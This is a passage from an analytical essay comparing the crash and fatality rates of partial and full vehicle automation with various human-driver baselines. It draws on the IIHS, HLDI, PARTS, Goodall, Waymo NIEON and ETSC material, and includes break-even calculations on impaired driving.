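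The fourth step is the most disputable. Someone who counts all lives equally, including those of drunk drivers, will not accept 3,300 more deaths a year to avoid shifting risk from some people to others. Other safety measures have also shifted risk. Early front airbags killed some children and small adults while saving many more people, and US regulators responded by changing the design rather than banning them.

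In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry concluded that automated systems are justifiable only if they promise to reduce harm compared with human driving, which it called a "positive balance of risks". It considered some unavoidable risk acceptable if the balance is positive. The hypothetical system would pass this test if it replaced all driving.

But the commission also put the protection of individuals ahead of utilitarian calculation, and said that those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people. That rule concerns a car that cannot avoid hitting someone, and is hard to extend to a small increase in risk spread over millions of unidentified pedestrians. The commission's report therefore supports counting total deaths more than it supports the fairness argument, although it does not settle which human driving to use for the comparison.

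### The difficulty of defining careful driving in advance

Specifying beforehand how careful a car should be is much harder than saying after a crash that it should have been more careful. Miller explains in *Better Than Whom?* (2026) that two good professional drivers may pass the same school in quite different ways, and nobody would call either of them negligent. Courts can decide afterwards what was reasonable, but software needs instructions in advance. If regulators define reasonable driving only after something has gone wrong, every crash becomes evidence that the car was not careful enough. Companies might respond by keeping their cars off busy streets.

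Others have had the same difficulty. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) found it unclear how anyone would apply in practice Koopman's earlier proposal to judge automated vehicles against a "reasonable human driver". When the British government asked for views on what careful and competent driving means, it received lists of behaviors but no clear definition. The European Transport Safety Council complained that a draft EU law required automated vehicles to anticipate hazards without providing a way to verify that they did.

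Miller proposes firm rules for places where the danger is obvious, such as school zones and construction sites, and accepts that elsewhere a bad outcome does not prove fault. This works well for the Santa Monica crash, because any experienced driver would have known without hindsight to slow down near a school at drop-off time.

Driving examiners also judge every day whether people will drive carefully, without a complete definition of carefulness. According to the British consultation, the Dutch authority RDW has considered assessing automated lane-keeping systems against a driver good enough to enter the national training program for examiners. An examiner can see whether a car slows near a school, though a test drive includes few of the rare situations in which people die.

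### The cost of delay

A stricter standard also takes longer to meet, and RAND built its model to show how many more people could die because of such delays. The British government cited delay as a reason for not requiring more than careful and competent driving.

Miller finds this objection the hardest to dismiss, but he thinks it would also justify any system that beat the average, however badly it drove around children, and he doubts that many people would accept that. Families for Safe Streets would reduce the harm from waiting by letting weaker systems operate in supervised pilots. Its example thresholds are two and four times safer than human drivers. Regulators can also save lives in the meantime by other means, and Koopman lists reducing drunk and distracted driving, increasing seat belt use and building safer roads.

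The harm from the delay depends on the technology. A robotaxi can legally take a drunk person home, so holding back one that is only slightly better than average could lead to more deaths. Delaying the hypothetical partial automation system would lead to more deaths only if enough drunk drivers would have used it illegally.

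## The case that assisted steering adds comfort and not safety

Researchers at IIHS and its sister organization, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which studies insurance claims, doubt that partial automation has made driving any safer. They have good evidence that crash avoidance technology prevents crashes, but no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents any more. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats" when IIHS (2024) published its main findings.

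People who make this case don't object to automation in general, and IIHS found a low injury-crash rate for Waymo's driverless cars. But IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says partial automation carries different risks, because supervising it is monotonous and many drivers trust it too much.

### What continuous steering could add

Most partial automation combines adaptive cruise control with lane centering, and each could in theory prevent crashes. Drivers who use adaptive cruise control leave longer gaps and tailgate less, and a car that stays in the middle of its lane should not drift off the road. Jessica Cicchino, the head of research at IIHS, reviews this evidence in *Convenience or safety system?* (2024), a paper on Nissan and BMW cars. The paper cites a field study of Cadillac owners in which hard braking was less common with Super Cruise, General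 Motors' hands-free system, than in manual driving under similar conditions.

Crash avoidance technology already targets the rear-end and lane departure crashes that partial automation might prevent, so partial automation can add safety only where that technology fails. Automatic emergency braking works less well at high speeds and with motorcycles and trucks, but partial automation uses similar sensors and may have the same weaknesses.

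Systems that work only on highways are also limited in how many crashes they can prevent. In 2021, 6% of police-reported crashes in the United States were rear-end or unintentional lane departure crashes on interstates. These systems could prevent a larger share of deaths, because interstate crashes are more severe. According to HLDI, road deaths would fall by at most 17% if automation drove every interstate mile without crashing.

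### The Nissan and BMW studies

HLDI studied two groups of cars in 2021. Its most useful measure was property damage liability claims, which cover damage that drivers do to other people's vehicles, as in a rear-end crash. Nissan Rogues from model years 2017–19 with collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer of these claims than those without. Adding adaptive cruise control or ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation system, brought no further reduction. HLDI's first Rogue study had linked ProPILOT to 12% fewer property damage claims, but that result was not statistically significant.

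The BMW study was larger. HLDI's *2013–17 BMW collision avoidance features* (2021) covers BMW and Mini cars over about 8 million insured vehicle years (one vehicle year is one car insured for a year). Property damage claims were:

- 12.8% lower with automatic emergency braking
- 24.7% lower with adaptive cruise control as well
- 25.0% lower with BMW's partial automation package, which adds lane centering.

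Lane centering therefore made almost no difference. The large gain seen with cruise control may have come from better emergency braking. Cicchino found that BMWs with cruise control also had an improved braking system, which on some models worked at all speeds instead of only up to 35 mph.

The injury results are a little more consistent with a benefit. Claims for injuries to other people were 26% lower with cruise control and 31% lower with the full package. But cars with the full package made up only 2% of the insured time, and the extra reduction was not statistically significant.

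Insurance data include many parking-lot collisions, which could hide a benefit on highways. Cicchino therefore examined police-reported crashes involving the same models in 17 states between 2013 and 2022. She counted only rear-end and lane departure crashes on interstates and similar limited-access highways. She estimated mileage from odometer readings and adjusted for state, model year, and the driver's age and gender.

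This time ProPILOT looked useful. Compared with Rogues without front crash prevention, rear-end crash rates were 49% lower with collision warning and emergency braking, 54% lower with adaptive cruise control added, and 62% lower with ProPILOT. For BMW she compared only lane departure crashes, because differences in emergency braking would have distorted the rear-end figures. BMWs with partial automation had 11% fewer lane departure crashes than BMWs with lane departure prevention alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

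### Why Cicchino distrusts the ProPILOT result

Cicchino then repeated the Nissan analysis on roads where drivers rarely use ProPILOT. Below 37 mph, its lane centering works only when the car is following another vehicle. If the system were preventing the crashes, its apparent benefit should have shrunk or vanished on slow roads. It was larger there:

| Crash type | Highways | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
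| --- | --- | --- |
| Rear-end | −26% | −43% |
| Lane departure | −25% | −31% |

The figures compare Rogues that had ProPILOT with Rogues that had only the relevant crash avoidance technology.

Something else about these cars or their owners must explain at least part of the difference, and better headlights are one possibility. Rogues of that age came with headlights that IIHS rated poor unless the buyer chose a premium package, and cars with ProPILOT were more likely to have better ones. Cicchino also found that the ProPILOT cars had 43% fewer lane departure crashes on highways in the dark, which fits this explanation.

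Headlights are probably not the whole explanation, though. IIHS has found that headlights with the better rating reduce single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15%, much less than 43%. They should also matter less in rear-end crashes, because the car ahead has taillights. Cicchino suggests that people who paid extra for ProPILOT may also have had different driving habits.

The slow-road check also has a weakness, because the odometer readings give each car's total mileage but not the roads it used. If ProPILOT owners did more of their driving on highways, the study would understate the benefit there and exaggerate it on slow roads. But for this to explain the whole 43% difference in rear-end crashes, the share of their mileage on slow roads would have to be 43% smaller than other Rogue owners', which seems too large a gap between buyers of the same model.

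### What these studies could miss

HLDI and Cicchino compared cars that had the system with cars that did not, but neither knew whether it was on when a car crashed. Many owners seldom use it. In one trial that Cicchino cites, drivers used Volvo's system for an average of only 8% to 20% of their highway miles, depending on the version. Among owners of General Motors cars with Super Cruise, 28% never used it.

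When drivers seldom use a system, even a large effect on crashes, good or bad, can be hard to detect in the car's overall crash rate. Suppose drivers have a system on for 15% of their highway miles, and those miles are otherwise as risky as the rest. If the system halved lane departure crashes while it was on, the car's overall rate of those crashes would fall by only 7.5%. If it doubled them, the rate would rise by 15%. The 95% confidence interval for the BMW result runs from 32% lower to 17% higher, so it is compatible with both. The studies are good evidence against a big benefit from owning a car with partial automation, but weak evidence about the system's effect while it is on.

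These results also show very little about deaths. The Rogues with ProPILOT had only 69 lane departure crashes on highways, and most of those would have been too minor to kill anyone. Cicchino also notes that the systems were early designs, which Nissan and BMW have since replaced.

### Newer cars

Larger studies of newer cars have mostly confirmed the contrast. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) pools data from NHTSA and 11 carmakers, not including Tesla. Its 2025 paper, *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance*, covers 98 million vehicles. Automatic emergency braking reduced rear-end crashes by 46% in cars from 2015–17 and by 52% in those from 2021–23.

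A second study, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), separated crashes by injury severity. Emergency braking cut rear-end crashes with moderate or worse injuries by 55%. Steering assistance had much smaller effects. Lane keeping assistance, which nudges a drifting car back, reduced single-vehicle road departures by 5.3%, and those with moderate or worse injuries by 9.2%. When cars also had lane centering, which steers continuously, the reductions were 4.4% and 10.6%. Lane centering therefore made no clear difference, although PARTS also had no record of whether it was on.

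The University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI, 2026) studied about 12 million General Motors vehicles from model years 2020–24. It reports that emergency braking reduced rear-end injury crashes by 57%, while lane keeping assistance reduced road departure injury crashes by 14%. The study's summary has no separate estimate for Super Cruise. An earlier comparison, which Cicchino cites, found no meaningful difference in highway crash risk between General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise.

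Mazda's cars show that carmakers can reduce insurance claims without lane centering. HLDI's *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025) compares six bundles of features over 11 million insured vehicle years. Emergency braking alone reduced property damage claims by 13%, and the fullest bundle reduced them by 39%. That bundle included adaptive cruise control, so it was not purely crash avoidance technology. Much of the extra reduction came from automatic braking in reverse. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) explains that reverse braking mainly prevents low-speed bumps in parking lots, which rarely kill anyone.

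Newer partial automation still depends heavily on a watchful driver to be safe. The motoring organization AAA (2025) drove several hands-on and hands-free systems through heavy traffic, for an average of 342 miles per car. Its testers recorded a notable event every 3.2 miles and had to intervene in 85% of these events. The most common problem was a poor response to another car cutting in. AAA measured performance and not crashes, so these figures don't show that the cars were more dangerous than human drivers.

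None of these studies isolates the effect of a system that drives on city streets. FSD Supervised could prevent or cause crashes that don't occur where highway systems operate, such as those at intersections. The 17% limit on the reduction in deaths doesn't apply to it. The IIHS conclusion is well supported for highway systems but largely untested for FSD Supervised.

### The European test

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) has turned the IIHS argument into a test for regulators. In June 2026 it urged transport ministers not to recognize the Dutch approval of FSD Supervised until someone other than Tesla had shown two things. According to ETSC's *Tesla “FSD (Supervised)”* (2026), the system must:

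1. improve safety beyond the crash avoidance technology that EU law already requires
2. introduce no new risks.

EU law already requires automatic emergency braking and emergency lane keeping. ETSC relies mainly on the IIHS research for the first point. Its *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) acknowledges that European and American systems differ, but asks RDW to publish evidence of an additional benefit.

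On the second point, ETSC cites NHTSA investigations into whether the American version runs red lights and fails to warn drivers when its cameras cannot see properly. Dutch drivers have also filmed the car crossing solid lines. In March 2026 the NTSB linked drivers' overreliance on assisted driving to two fatal crashes and concluded that such systems "function primarily as convenience features rather than safety enhancements". In September, ETSC (2026) asked the EU to reject two of Tesla's speed functions, arguing that the one that lets the car exceed the limit breaks UN and EU rules. Tesla has reduced how far the car can exceed the limit but still lets it do so.

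The second requirement is too strict if taken literally. Automatic emergency braking would fail it because the system occasionally brakes for no reason, which could cause a crash. A more sensible version is that any new risks must not outweigh the benefit.

Partial automation should have to meet the first requirement too, though carmakers could object that nobody expects other convenience features, such as heated seats, to save lives. Partial automation steers the car and sometimes makes dangerous errors. If it has no safety benefit, nothing makes up for the errors that drivers fail to catch. It could still be harmless overall if drivers caught every error, but that would need evidence too.

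RDW can partly answer ETSC. The law required it to find only equivalent safety, and its comparison with recent Teslas driven without the system is close to what ETSC wants. But without published crash rates, outsiders cannot check the result.

Jakobi reports that the European Commission will require further safety changes before the system can receive EU-wide approval. Oversight after approval is less settled. At a meeting in July, a Swiss representative asked whether RDW would analyze safety data for other countries that adopt its decision. RDW replied that it would contact a country's authorities if a situation arose there, according to ETSC.

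### A human driver with the same equipment

If emergency braking supplies most of the gain, drivers can get most of it without partial automation. New cars generally have emergency braking. EU law requires it, and in the United States, 20 carmakers accounting for 99% of light vehicle sales promised to make it standard by September 2022. Someone who replaces an old car with one that has partial automation will probably be safer, but would keep most of that improvement even if they never switched the automation on.

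The rate without the system, hᵢ in the identity, should therefore be the rate for a human driving the same car with its crash avoidance technology working. The US average of 1.10 is too high because it includes many older cars without the technology.

If crash avoidance technology in every car reduced the average rate by just 9%, it would fall from 1.10 to 1.0 deaths per 100 million miles, the same as the hypothetical system. Replacing all driving with the system would then save no lives, instead of 3,300. If the sober rate fell by the same proportion, from 0.78 to 0.71, the system would add 0.29 deaths per 100 million miles of sober driving instead of 0.22.

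A 9% reduction in road deaths is plausible. Very roughly, rear-end collisions account for 7% of US road deaths, pedestrians and cyclists for 20%, and single-vehicle road departures for 30%. PARTS estimates that the relevant technology reduces moderate or serious injury crashes of these types by about 55%, 10% and 9% respectively, although the pedestrian figure is very uncertain. If deaths fell in the same proportions, the total reduction would be about 9%.

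The real correction is probably smaller. Many fatal crashes happen at speeds where the technology helps less, and the 1.10 already reflects some of its benefit because millions of cars have it. But even a 5% reduction would remove more than half of the hypothetical system's advantage over the average driver.

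## Which human driver to compare with

Suppose that every car had the same crash avoidance technology. The hypothetical system would still look safe or dangerous depending on which human driver it had to beat. Its own fatality rate is 1.0 in every row of this table:

| Baseline | Fatality rate | Rate with the system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alcohol-impaired driver | 33 | 97% lower |
| Average driver | 1.10 | 9% lower |
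| Sober driver | 0.78 | 28% higher |
| Competent driver | roughly 0.5 to 0.7 | roughly 40% to 100% higher |

Someone deciding whether to switch the system on has another baseline, which is their own driving on that trip.

The first three rates are the reference rates. The fourth is harder to estimate because nobody counts the miles people drive while sober, rested and attentive. The best evidence comes from cameras inside cars.

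### Goodall's model driver

Noah Goodall, of the Virginia Transportation Research Council, objects to using the average driver as a baseline because a car that matches that driver is "somewhere between drunk and sober". In *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* (2021), he therefore estimated the crash rate of a "model driver" who is sober, rested, attentive and cautious.

Crash reports alone aren't enough to answer this, because they omit the distracted trips that ended safely. Goodall used a naturalistic driving study, in which researchers fit cameras, radar and other sensors to volunteers' own cars and record everyday driving. The largest such study in the United States followed more than 3,500 people for one to two years each and covered over 35 million miles, according to Virginia Tech's *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database*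 (2016).

His main inputs come from the 2016 analysis of those recordings by Dingus, Guo and colleagues, *Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data*. They examined 905 crashes that caused injury or property damage, along with 19,732 short samples of driving in which nothing went wrong. Analysts watched both sets of video and noted whether the driver was distracted, impaired or making an error. Goodall took four numbers from the results:

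- 68.3% of crashes involved distraction.
- 51.93% of ordinary driving involved distraction.
- Distraction doubled the risk of a crash compared with model driving.
- 12.3% of crashes happened during model driving.

He still needed the share of ordinary driving that counted as model driving. Calling that share b, he worked backwards from the doubled risk:

(0.683 / 0.5193) / (0.123 / b) = 2, so b = 0.187

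Model driving therefore made up 18.7% of driving but only 12.3% of crashes, so driving as a whole was about 1.5 times as risky as model driving (0.187 / 0.123). *Automated Vehicle Crash Rate Comparison Using Naturalistic Data*, by Blanco, Atwood and colleagues, gives an overall rate of 20.2 crashes per million miles. Goodall divided this by 1.5 to get 13.5 for the model driver, a third lower.

He used the same method to remove one risk factor at a time:

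| Driving | Crashes per million miles |
| --- | --- |
| All driving | 20.2 |
| Sober | 20.1 |
| Rested | 20.1 |
| Cautious | 14.8 |
| Attentive | 13.5 |
| Model driving (all four) | 13.5 |

The last two rows are suspicious. If caution and attention each reduce crashes substantially, a driver who is both cautious and attentive should crash less often than one who is only attentive.

The problem is probably Goodall's figure of 18.7%. Richard Young, a driving-safety consultant, re-analyzed the same Dingus recordings in *Adjusted Crash Odds Ratio Estimates of Driver Behavior Errors*. He reports a distracting task in 51.9% of the samples of ordinary driving, a driving error in 9.0% and impairment in 1.9%. Even if these never overlapped, they would add up to 62.8%, so at least 37% of driving was free of all three, which is twice Goodall's figure. With 37% in place of 18.7%, all driving would be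 about three times as risky as model driving, and the model driver would have fewer than 7 crashes per million miles.

The mismatch may arise because the doubled risk is for distraction alone, while the 68.3% includes crashes in which a distracted driver also made an error.

Goodall's 1.5 is still a good estimate for a narrower comparison, with a driver who pays attention but may have other faults. Drivers who were not distracted had 31.7% of the crashes in 48.1% of the driving, so their crash rate was about two-thirds of the average. This calculation doesn't depend on the doubtful number.

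The threefold difference applies to a driver who is attentive and unimpaired and makes no errors, and nobody drives like that all year. It probably also exaggerates the gap, because analysts look harder for errors when they know that a crash followed. The results depend heavily on how crashes are coded. In Young's comparison of two versions of the database, the share of crashes with a driver error was 73.7% in the first and 50.7% in the second. A real competent driver is probably somewhere between the two estimates.

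The effect of attention is also uncertain. "Distraction" in these data ranges from eating, which multiplied crash risk by 1.8, to dialing a handheld phone, which multiplied it by 12. NHTSA describes a later analysis of the recordings that compared crashes with normal driving by the same person at a similar speed, at a similar time of day, and in similar weather. In that analysis, any use of a handheld phone multiplied crash risk by 1.8, compared with 3.6 in the Dingus study.

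### Minor crashes and deaths give different baselines

In Goodall's table, removing drunk driving lowers the crash rate by only 0.5%, or about 2% without the rounding in his calculation. The same change lowers the reference rate for deaths by 29%, from 1.10 to 0.78.

The main reason is that most of the crashes in the recordings were minor. Dingus and colleagues left out the mildest ones, which were 628 "low-risk tire strikes" according to AAA Foundation's *Prevalence of Drowsy-Driving Crashes*. But the remaining rate of 20.2 crashes per million miles is still about ten times the national rate of police-reported crashes. At the US fatality rate, 35 million miles of driving would produce about 0.4 deaths, so the biggest study of its kind was far too small to show what causes fatal crashes.

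The volunteers probably also drove drunk less often than the public, because people who often drive drunk have good reason to refuse a research camera in their car.

Other studies suggest that alcohol raises the risk of a fatal crash more than the risk of crashing at all. An NHTSA case-control study found that a driver with a blood alcohol concentration of .08 was about 3.9 times as likely to crash as a driver with none. For fatal crashes, Chihuri and colleagues put the figure at about 61 times. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the second covers everyone above .08, including some very drunk drivers. The gap is still large, which would make sense if drunk drivers tend to crash at higher speeds and react later or not at all.

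Nobody knows how much distraction contributes to deaths. Police attributed 8% of fatal crashes in 2021 to it, but IIHS's *Distracted driving* describes such figures as almost certainly too low, because drivers don't volunteer that they were on the phone and there is seldom other evidence. NHTSA instead used naturalistic data to estimate that distraction was involved in 29% of all crashes in 2019 and in 10,546 deaths, which is also about 29% of that year's deaths. So the agency seems to have assumed that distraction is as common in fatal crashes as in minor ones, and the alcohol figures show why that assumption is risky.

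Whether a system appears safer than a sober driver can depend on whether we count all crashes or only deaths. Suppose the hypothetical system has 9% fewer crashes of every severity than the average driver. It would crash 18.4 times per million miles, compared with 20.1 for a sober driver, so a manufacturer could truthfully advertise that it crashes less often than a sober human. Yet it would kill 28% more people per mile than sober drivers do. Compared with an attentive driver, who crashes 13.5 times per million miles, it would do worse on crashes as well.

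Goodall's table of possible benchmarks applies the model driver's 33% reduction to deaths as well as crashes. Applied to the reference rates, that reduction would give a death rate of 0.73, only slightly below the 0.78 for drivers who are merely sober. This is too lenient a benchmark for deaths, because alcohol has almost no weight in the crashes behind the 33% figure.

A better estimate of the competent driver's rate starts at 0.78 and subtracts the deaths caused by distraction. If paying attention prevents the same share of deaths as it does of minor crashes, the rate falls by a third, to about 0.52. If distraction causes only 8% of deaths, as police reports suggest, and paying attention would prevent all of them, the rate is 0.72. These two rates are the limits of the range in the first table.

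Both limits still include sober, attentive people who drive too fast, so a cautious driver might do better. Young found that exceeding the speed limit multiplied the odds of a crash by about 5, while driving within the limit but too fast for the conditions multiplied them by about 70. Hindsight probably inflates the second number, since an analyst who has just watched a crash can easily conclude that the speed was unsafe.

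Goodall warned against relying on a single measure, and wrote that a drop in minor crashes does not excuse a rise in serious ones. But he recommended starting with crashes of all kinds, because they are common enough to count. He calculated that 222,400 miles without a crash would show with 95% confidence that an automated car is at least as safe as the model driver. That distance makes the test practical, but a company could pass it without showing anything about deaths.

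The same issue affects comparisons with the average driver. IIHS found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, but that figure covers every crash that people would normally report to the police, so it shows little about deaths. Waymo's own researchers calculate separate human crash rates for each level of severity, and for freeways and surface streets (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025, *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*).

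### Waymo's simulated attentive driver

Waymo has also tried to avoid the problem of counting rare crashes by simulating a very good driver in the moments before a collision. This simulated driver, called NIEON, is unimpaired and always has its eyes on the conflict. Waymo used it to defend its car after the Santa Monica crash. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) describes how NIEON performed in reconstructions of fatal crashes. Waymo first released the results in 2022, so they apply to its software from that time.

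The model has two main parts:

1. **Response time.** The clock starts when another road user does something surprising, such as turning across the car's path. The faster the evidence of danger builds up, the sooner the model reacts. Waymo fitted this part to recordings of real drivers who had their eyes on the road.
2. **Evasive action.** The simulated driver brakes hard, up to 8.3 meters per second squared, and may also swerve left or right. The braking and swerving limits come largely from what people did in real crashes and near-crashes.

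Although a single fixed reaction time would be simpler, the usual methods make people look too slow in sudden emergencies and too quick in ones that develop gradually, according to Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety*. Waymo also says that no human is as consistently attentive as NIEON.

The researchers requested records of all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them, and 72 involved vehicles and roads suitable for the simulation. The researchers then simulated these crashes with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. In the 52 simulations where the software replaced the driver who had created the dangerous situation, it never created that situation itself.

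In another 36 simulations the software had to respond to someone else's mistake and had some chance of preventing the crash. It avoided 20 of these without any emergency maneuver, for example by slowing early. That left 16 conflicts that required urgent braking or steering, and the researchers ran NIEON in those:

| Driver | Crashes prevented | Reduction in serious injury risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
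| Waymo's software | 12 of 16 | 93% |
| NIEON | 10 of 16 | 84% |

Waymo's software prevented only two more of the 16 crashes than NIEON did, but it did better in all six that NIEON failed to prevent, mainly because it reacted earlier. In three of those six, NIEON had not begun to brake or swerve before the impact, so even perfect attention does not give a human enough time in every emergency.

The test leaves out everything a good driver does before the emergency, which was Koopman's objection after the Santa Monica crash. NIEON replaces Waymo's software only after the conflict has begun, so it starts at the software's speed and position. In one simulation, the real driver had been traveling just under the speed limit, while Waymo's software was traveling at the limit. NIEON started at the higher speed, and its risk of serious injury was higher than in the original crash.

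Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that NIEON measures only the response to a conflict. That omits a lot, since in their results the software avoided 20 of the 36 crashes by never entering the conflict.

Another criticism concerns the choice of crashes. *The NIEON Driver Benchmark and the Two-Sided Coin for AV safety* accepts NIEON as a sensible goal but points out that a safe automated car must also avoid mistakes that people would not make. A collection of human crashes contains few situations that people find easy but software handles badly, so Waymo's software could do well on the whole collection and still be dangerous at, for example, an oddly marked construction site.

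This matters even more for partial automation. A system could brake sooner than any human when it recognizes a hazard, but also steer toward a barrier that an attentive driver would never have hit. That system could therefore beat NIEON in all 16 conflicts and still have a fatality rate of 1.0. A good result in such a test is evidence only that the car responds well in an emergency.

### What "safer than average" promises a buyer

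A regulator may compare the system with the average driver or a competent one, but buyers are more likely to compare it with themselves, and most of them think highly of their own driving. Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, surveyed 504 US drivers online. Of these, 81% rated themselves safer than the median driver, as Goodall reports, and the typical participant claimed to be safer than 74% of drivers.

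Many of them must be wrong, because only half of drivers can be safer than the median. But a small number of very dangerous drivers pull up the average fatality rate, so far more than half of drivers can be safer than average. At the reference rates, sober people drive 99% of the miles and have a combined rate of 0.78, well below the average of 1.10. Many sober people who believe they are safer than average are therefore right, even if they are no safer than the median.

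This makes "safer than the average driver" a poor promise to a buyer. It could be true of the hypothetical system, yet a typical sober buyer who switched it on would go from a rate of 0.78 to 1.0, and a competent driver might double their own risk. The promise would mean something to these buyers only if the system were safer than their own driving, and its manufacturer doesn't know how well they drive.

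The added danger for one person is small. If 38,000 people each drove 12,000 miles a year with the system instead of driving sober without it, about one more person would die each year, and that person might be in another car or on foot. A buyer could reasonably accept that much extra personal risk for more comfortable driving. But nearly all buyers will drive for decades without a fatal crash, so they can't learn from their own experience that the system is making them less safe and depend on what the manufacturer tells them.

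The right baseline also changes from trip to trip. A careful driver who is safer than the system on a weekday morning may be far more dangerous after a night without sleep. Virginia Tech reported that drivers who were visibly angry, sad or agitated had nearly ten times the crash risk of model drivers. A company could honestly promise only something like "safer than you when you are in no state to drive", and it could not say that about a system that needs an alert person to supervise it.

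Nees also asked how safe a self-driving car should be before people would ride in one, buy one or allow them on public roads. Most participants wanted it to be safer than they thought they were. For public roads, the typical answer was about 9 percentile points above the participant's own rating, although the most common choices were between the 95th and 99th percentiles. Some people may have meant that the car should be as good as the best human drivers.

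Goodall doubts that anyone can turn these answers into a standard. Suppose a driver at the 40th percentile believes they are at the 70th and asks for a car at the 90th. They may mean the 90th percentile itself, or 20 points better than they are, which would be the 60th. There is also no good public data on the crash rate at each percentile. The naturalistic study recorded 1,148 crashes among 3,546 people, so a large share of them had none, and a car held to the 99th percentile might never be allowed to crash.

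## Who uses the system, and what driving it replaces

The estimate of 3,300 fewer deaths a year assumed that everyone uses the hypothetical system for every mile. Real drivers choose when to switch such systems on, and they use them for only some of their driving. The effect on deaths depends heavily on how much of that driving they do while drunk.

### The effect of partial use

If sober drivers use the system for 10% of their miles and impaired drivers never use it, then at the reference rates the fatality rate on those 329 billion miles rises from 0.78 to 1.0, which adds about 730 US deaths a year. If instead only impaired drivers use it, also for 10% of their miles, it covers only 3.3 billion miles, but the rate on those miles falls from 33 to 1.0, which prevents about 1,060 deaths a year. Both figures are illustrations.

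In real use, the system would replace a mixture of impaired and sober driving, so there must be a break-even point. Let p be the impaired share of the miles driven with the system and q the impaired share of all miles. Let the fatality rates be s for the system, a for average driving, b for sober driving and d for impaired driving.

1. Without the system, the miles it covers would have had a rate of b + p(d − b).
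2. The system prevents deaths if s is lower than that, so p(d − b) must be greater than s − b.
3. The average for all driving is a = b + q(d − b), so d − b = (a − b)/q.
4. Substituting this into step 2 gives the condition:

p/q > (s − b)/(a − b)

At the reference rates, the right-hand side is (1.0 − 0.78)/(1.10 − 0.78), or about 0.69. Impaired driving makes up 1% of all miles, so it must make up at least 0.69% of the system's miles. The next table applies this threshold to a system that covers 10% of all US miles.

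| Impaired share of the system's miles | Relative to all driving | Change in US deaths per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | none | +740 |
| 0.5% | half | +200 |
| 0.69% | about two thirds | 0 |
| 1% | the same | −330 |
| 2% | twice | −1,400 |

A system that is safer than the average driver therefore increases deaths if its users are even somewhat soberer than the population. The threshold is also higher if the human drivers have the same crash avoidance technology. If that technology lowers both the average and the sober rate by 5%, the threshold rises from 0.69 to 0.85.

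### A check with a lower estimate of drunk drivers' risk

The impaired rate of 33 is the least certain of the reference rates, but the condition in step 4 does not depend on it. The threshold should therefore hardly change if drunk driving is much less dangerous than assumed. Levitt and Porter's estimate that drunk drivers are only 13 times as dangerous as sober ones is a good test of this.

Their method needs no count of the drunk drivers on the road. It sorts fatal two-car crashes into those with two drunk drivers (DD), two sober drivers (SS) and one of each (DS). If drunk and sober drivers mix at random, doubling the number of drunk drivers doubles their encounters with sober drivers and quadruples their encounters with each other. The number of drunk drivers therefore cancels out of the following ratio, which depends only on their relative risk, r:

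DS² / (DD × SS) = (r + 1)² / r

If drunk drivers were no more dangerous than sober ones, the ratio would be 4. At 13 times the risk it is about 15.

Drunk drivers don't mix with other drivers entirely at random. They are more likely to meet each other near bars at closing time, which adds to the crashes between two drunk drivers and makes the method understate their risk. The data are also from 1983 to 1993, when "legally drunk" meant a blood alcohol concentration above .10, as Dunn and Tefft (2016) point out in *How dangerous are drinking drivers now?*

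If drunk drivers are 13 times as dangerous and account for 30% of deaths, they must drive about 3.2% of all miles. The impaired rate is then about 10 and the sober rate 0.80. The threshold is still about two thirds, (1.0 − 0.80)/(1.10 − 0.80). Impaired driving would have to make up 2.1% of the system's miles instead of 0.69%, but it would also be three times as common on the road as in the earlier estimate.

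### Who the users are

People who use partial automation differ considerably from the people who cause drunk-driving deaths. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of about 600 US owners. Only 4% of the Super Cruise users were under 35, and 61% were 55 or older. Tesla Autopilot users were younger, with 25% under 35 and 31% at least 55. The recruitment method may exaggerate this contrast, since the researchers reached most of the Super Cruise users by phone and most of the Tesla users online.

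Among drivers involved in fatal crashes, those aged 21 to 24 were the most likely to be alcohol-impaired, at 28%, according to NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2024 Data* (2026). Young men also seem to drive worse than older people at the same blood alcohol concentration. Zador, Krawchuk and Voas (2000) estimated that a concentration of .09 multiplies the risk of dying in a single-vehicle crash by 11 for drivers aged 35 and over, but by 52 for men aged 16 to 20. Replacing the driving of drunk young men would save the most lives, but very few Super Cruise users are young men.

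Users probably also have higher incomes than other drivers, since these systems come mainly on recent cars and Ford charges a subscription for hands-free BlueCruise. Users should become more varied as the technology spreads. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) reports that several manufacturers plan to sell supervised systems for city streets from 2026.

Even then, systems in cars cannot replace the driving of impaired motorcyclists. A quarter of the motorcyclists in fatal crashes in 2024 were impaired.

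### Where and when they use it

Owners mostly use these systems on easy roads. *How do drivers use automation?* (2019) sorted Autopilot owners into four groups by how often they used it and in what conditions. One group used it very often, and the next used it frequently, on freeways and in clear weather. The other two used it less, and only on freeways in clear weather with no traffic.

Drivers in a study by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023) used partial automation more than 70% of the time, but less when driving was more demanding. Drivers in the Volvo trial described earlier used it for only 8% to 20% of highway miles, so use evidently varies widely between systems and groups of drivers.

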